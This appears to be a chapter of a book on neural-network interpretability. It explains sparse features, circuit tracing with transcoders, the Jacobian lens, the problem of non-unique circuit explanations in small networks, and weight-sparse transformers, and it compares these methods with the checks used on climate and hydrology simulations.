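n₁ = river − 0.5 × tax − 0.5 × football

n₂ = 0.87 × tax − 0.87 × football

A text about rivers alone, with strength 1, gives n₁ = 1 and n₂ = 0. The reading for a topic is the sum of each neuron's value times the topic's weight for that neuron. Here the readings are 1 for river and −0.5 for each of the others, which is right if negative readings count as zero. If the text is also about tax, with strength 0.5, the neurons become 0.75 and about 0.43, and the readings are 0.75 for river and about zero for tax, instead of 1 and 0.5. This method works well only if few topics are active at once, so researchers look for descriptions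 in which most features are zero.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. Researchers there trained a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of a language model's MLPs. They call the transcoder's units features, and the training penalised both errors and active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. The researchers then named features by looking at the texts that activated them. Many features had an obvious theme, such as the word "digital" or the names of celebrities.

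### Tracing a sum

To explain one answer, Ameisen and colleagues proceed as follows.

1. They run the model on the prompt and put the transcoder in place of the MLPs. They add back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, as "error nodes", and hold attention at its original values.
2. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, which is its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection. A feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 contributes 0.6.
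3. They remove the features that hardly affect the answer, which typically leaves a tenth of them and loses about 20% of the explanation. They group similar features by hand.
4. They change some features in the original model and check whether the rest respond as the graph of contributions predicts.

One prompt asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59. The graph contained a path that estimated the sum as roughly 92 and another that combined the final digits, 6 and 9, into a result ending in 5, and together they favoured 95. When the researchers reversed the features for the final 6, the model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. When they reversed those for the final 9, it answered 91, although adding 6 to 6 would have given 92. The results are better evidence for two separate paths than for any exact rule for the digits.

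Addition also let them check their labels against something close to a known answer. They ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded exactly when each feature was active. This exposed many mistakes in the labels they had given features after reading example texts. For instance, they had labeled a feature for "6 + 9" as one for any sum ending in 5. No similar check exists for a feature that seems to concern refusing a request, and Ameisen and colleagues expect labels for such features to be less reliable.

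### How much the graphs account for

In a small 18-layer language model, replacing the MLPs with the largest transcoder left the most likely next token unchanged for 50% of test prompts. The test left out the easiest cases by using only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. Ameisen and colleagues then add error nodes that correct the remaining differences for a particular prompt, so the outputs match exactly by construction. For one example prompt, they could trace 61% of the influence on the answer back to the prompt through features alone. The rest came through error nodes, which have no explanation.

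They also compared the predicted influence of one feature on another with the effect of disabling the first. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ranked all the effects correctly. When they disturbed the model, the predictions were reasonably good one layer later and much worse many layers later. These figures measure different things, so they cannot be combined into a single percentage of the model's behaviour explained.

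The method leaves some answers almost entirely unexplained. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph shows that this came from the earlier "Sally" but not why the model attended to it, because the method takes attention patterns as given. When a request for malicious software was written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as showing a model's steps only partially.

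The transcoder is an emulator, with the same weakness as emulators in climate models. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even if it matched the original perfectly on the training data, it might use a different mechanism or give different answers on unfamiliar text.

### Words a model is ready to use

The Jacobian lens, a newer method from Anthropic, estimates which words a network's internal state makes it likely to use, now or later (Gurnee et al., 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). At each layer, Gurnee and colleagues calculate how a small change in the residual stream would affect the last layer, at the same token and at all later ones. They average this over 1,000 prompts to remove most of the effects specific to any one text, which leaves mainly the general tendency to use a word. The result is one table of numbers per layer, which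 can be used to turn any internal state into a ranked list of words.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and "introspect deeply", but it only counted to five. While it counted, the lists of words included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the states that a few such words can describe. When they suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently but did worse at complex reasoning that it had to do without writing it down.

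They tested the idea further by training a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it. Removing associated words such as "honest" and "integrity" from the J-space largely undid the improvement. This is stronger evidence than a probe would give, because it shows that the model relied on these internal states.

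However, the lens covers only part of a model. It finds concepts that correspond to single tokens, its lists for the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and most of the model's features are outside the J-space. Knowing that "halfway" is present also does not explain how the model computed that it was halfway. Outsiders have begun to check the work. Dehaene and Naccache (2026, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*) questioned one of the researchers over several weeks, and the report changed partly in response. *J-Space* reproduced a small example on a model that anyone can download.

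### Several explanations of one small network

Interventions can refute a proposed mechanism, but more than one mechanism may fit the results. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, meaning every part of it that connects inputs to output.

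There is more than one way to calculate exclusive-or. One method works out "A or B" and "A and B", and outputs 1 if only the first is true. Another works out "A but not B" and "B but not A", and outputs 1 if either is true.

| A | B | A or B | A and B | A but not B | B but not A | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
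| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To test whether some neurons represent "A or B", a researcher runs the network on the inputs 1 and 0, then on 0 and 0, and then repeats the first run with those neurons' values copied in from the second. If the neurons represent "A or B", the output should change from 1 to 0. A proposed mechanism passes perfectly if every such exchange has the predicted effect.

Méloux and colleagues tried two candidate methods of calculation, and both passed perfectly. Together, the methods fitted the network in 159 ways, matching each part of the calculation to different neurons or ranges of values. In a separate search, they found 85 circuits that computed exclusive-or by themselves, each with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations as logical steps. Some of these circuits may differ only by a redundant connection, which would make the total less alarming, but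 the two methods of calculation differ in substance.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several tasks reduced the number, but only up to four tasks. The last few layers of a larger network that distinguished images of the digits 0 and 1 contained 3,209 valid circuits.

This ambiguity differs from that of the two reservoirs, where the flow record was compatible with either order. Here the researchers could read every weight, but the weights did not determine a single simpler description. Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that uniqueness is unnecessary if an explanation predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. They point out that physicists use two formulations of mechanics that make identical predictions. The reply works as long as the explanations predict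 the same result for every change anyone intends to make. It doesn't help an engineer who wants to remove one step of a calculation and has several incompatible accounts of where that step is. The problem may be smaller in language models because they are far larger and have many more tasks to learn, but Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks so has to demonstrate it.

### Networks trained to be sparse

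Training a network whose parts are separate may be easier than separating them afterwards. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each neuron had few connections and could not easily spread a concept over many others.

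They then chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of text in a program should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other part of the model was frozen at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Disabling only the circuit severely harmed performance, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient. This is a stricter standard than Méloux and colleagues used for their 85 circuits.

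The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark.

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the tokens so far, and compares the average with a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted that it would fail on long lists. If the threshold is 0.15, two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, which correctly signals a list within a list, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05. The model did fail on longer lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting a previously unknown failure from a mechanism is good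 evidence for the mechanism, much as predicting the age differences between neighbouring trees was for the beech forest model.

The circuits explain very little of what a language model does. The researchers interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Sparse models are also extremely inefficient to train and run. For a given total number of weights, making a model sparser made it easier to interpret but worse at predicting code. Making the model larger improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have not been able to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable ones. The trade-off between accuracy and interpretability that Rudin calls a myth therefore looks more real in language models, at least with present methods.

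*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights and found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. The restriction to non-zero weights matters because nearly all the weights in these sparse models are zero, and a zero weight is trivially easy to explain.

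### What carries over from simulation practice

Interventions carry over best to neural networks. A researcher can disable a neuron and rerun a network in seconds, while the comparisons that traced CESM2's fault took many centuries of simulated climate. The difficulties carry over too. The effects of restoring two of CESM2's older ice schemes separately did not sum to the effect of restoring both, and when two neurons do the same job, each can appear useless if only one is disabled at a time. Reversing a feature, as Ameisen and colleagues did, may also put a network into a state that no text would produce, and its response there may be weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

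Simpler models are useful for comparison, as Held's hierarchy is in climate science, but the comparison is less reliable for networks. A climate modeller who removes the clouds knows which process is missing and which equations remain. A sparse network trained from scratch, however, may learn a different method from an ordinary one. The failure on long lists suggests that the two kinds of network share at least one method. To link the two more directly, Gao and colleagues have started to train sparse models alongside an existing ordinary model, with connections that translate between them at every layer, but their results are preliminary.

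Checks on internal variables are the hardest to transfer from hydrology to neural networks. A hydrologist can compare a model's soil store with readings from a sensor in the ground, but a person names a network's feature after reading examples, and there is usually nothing to measure it against. Even with measurements, researchers need to compare a good match with a baseline like the hydrologists' NonSense model. They can get one by applying a probe to a network with random weights. They can also test a tracing method by building a small network by hand to count brackets and checking whether the method recovers the rule they put in.
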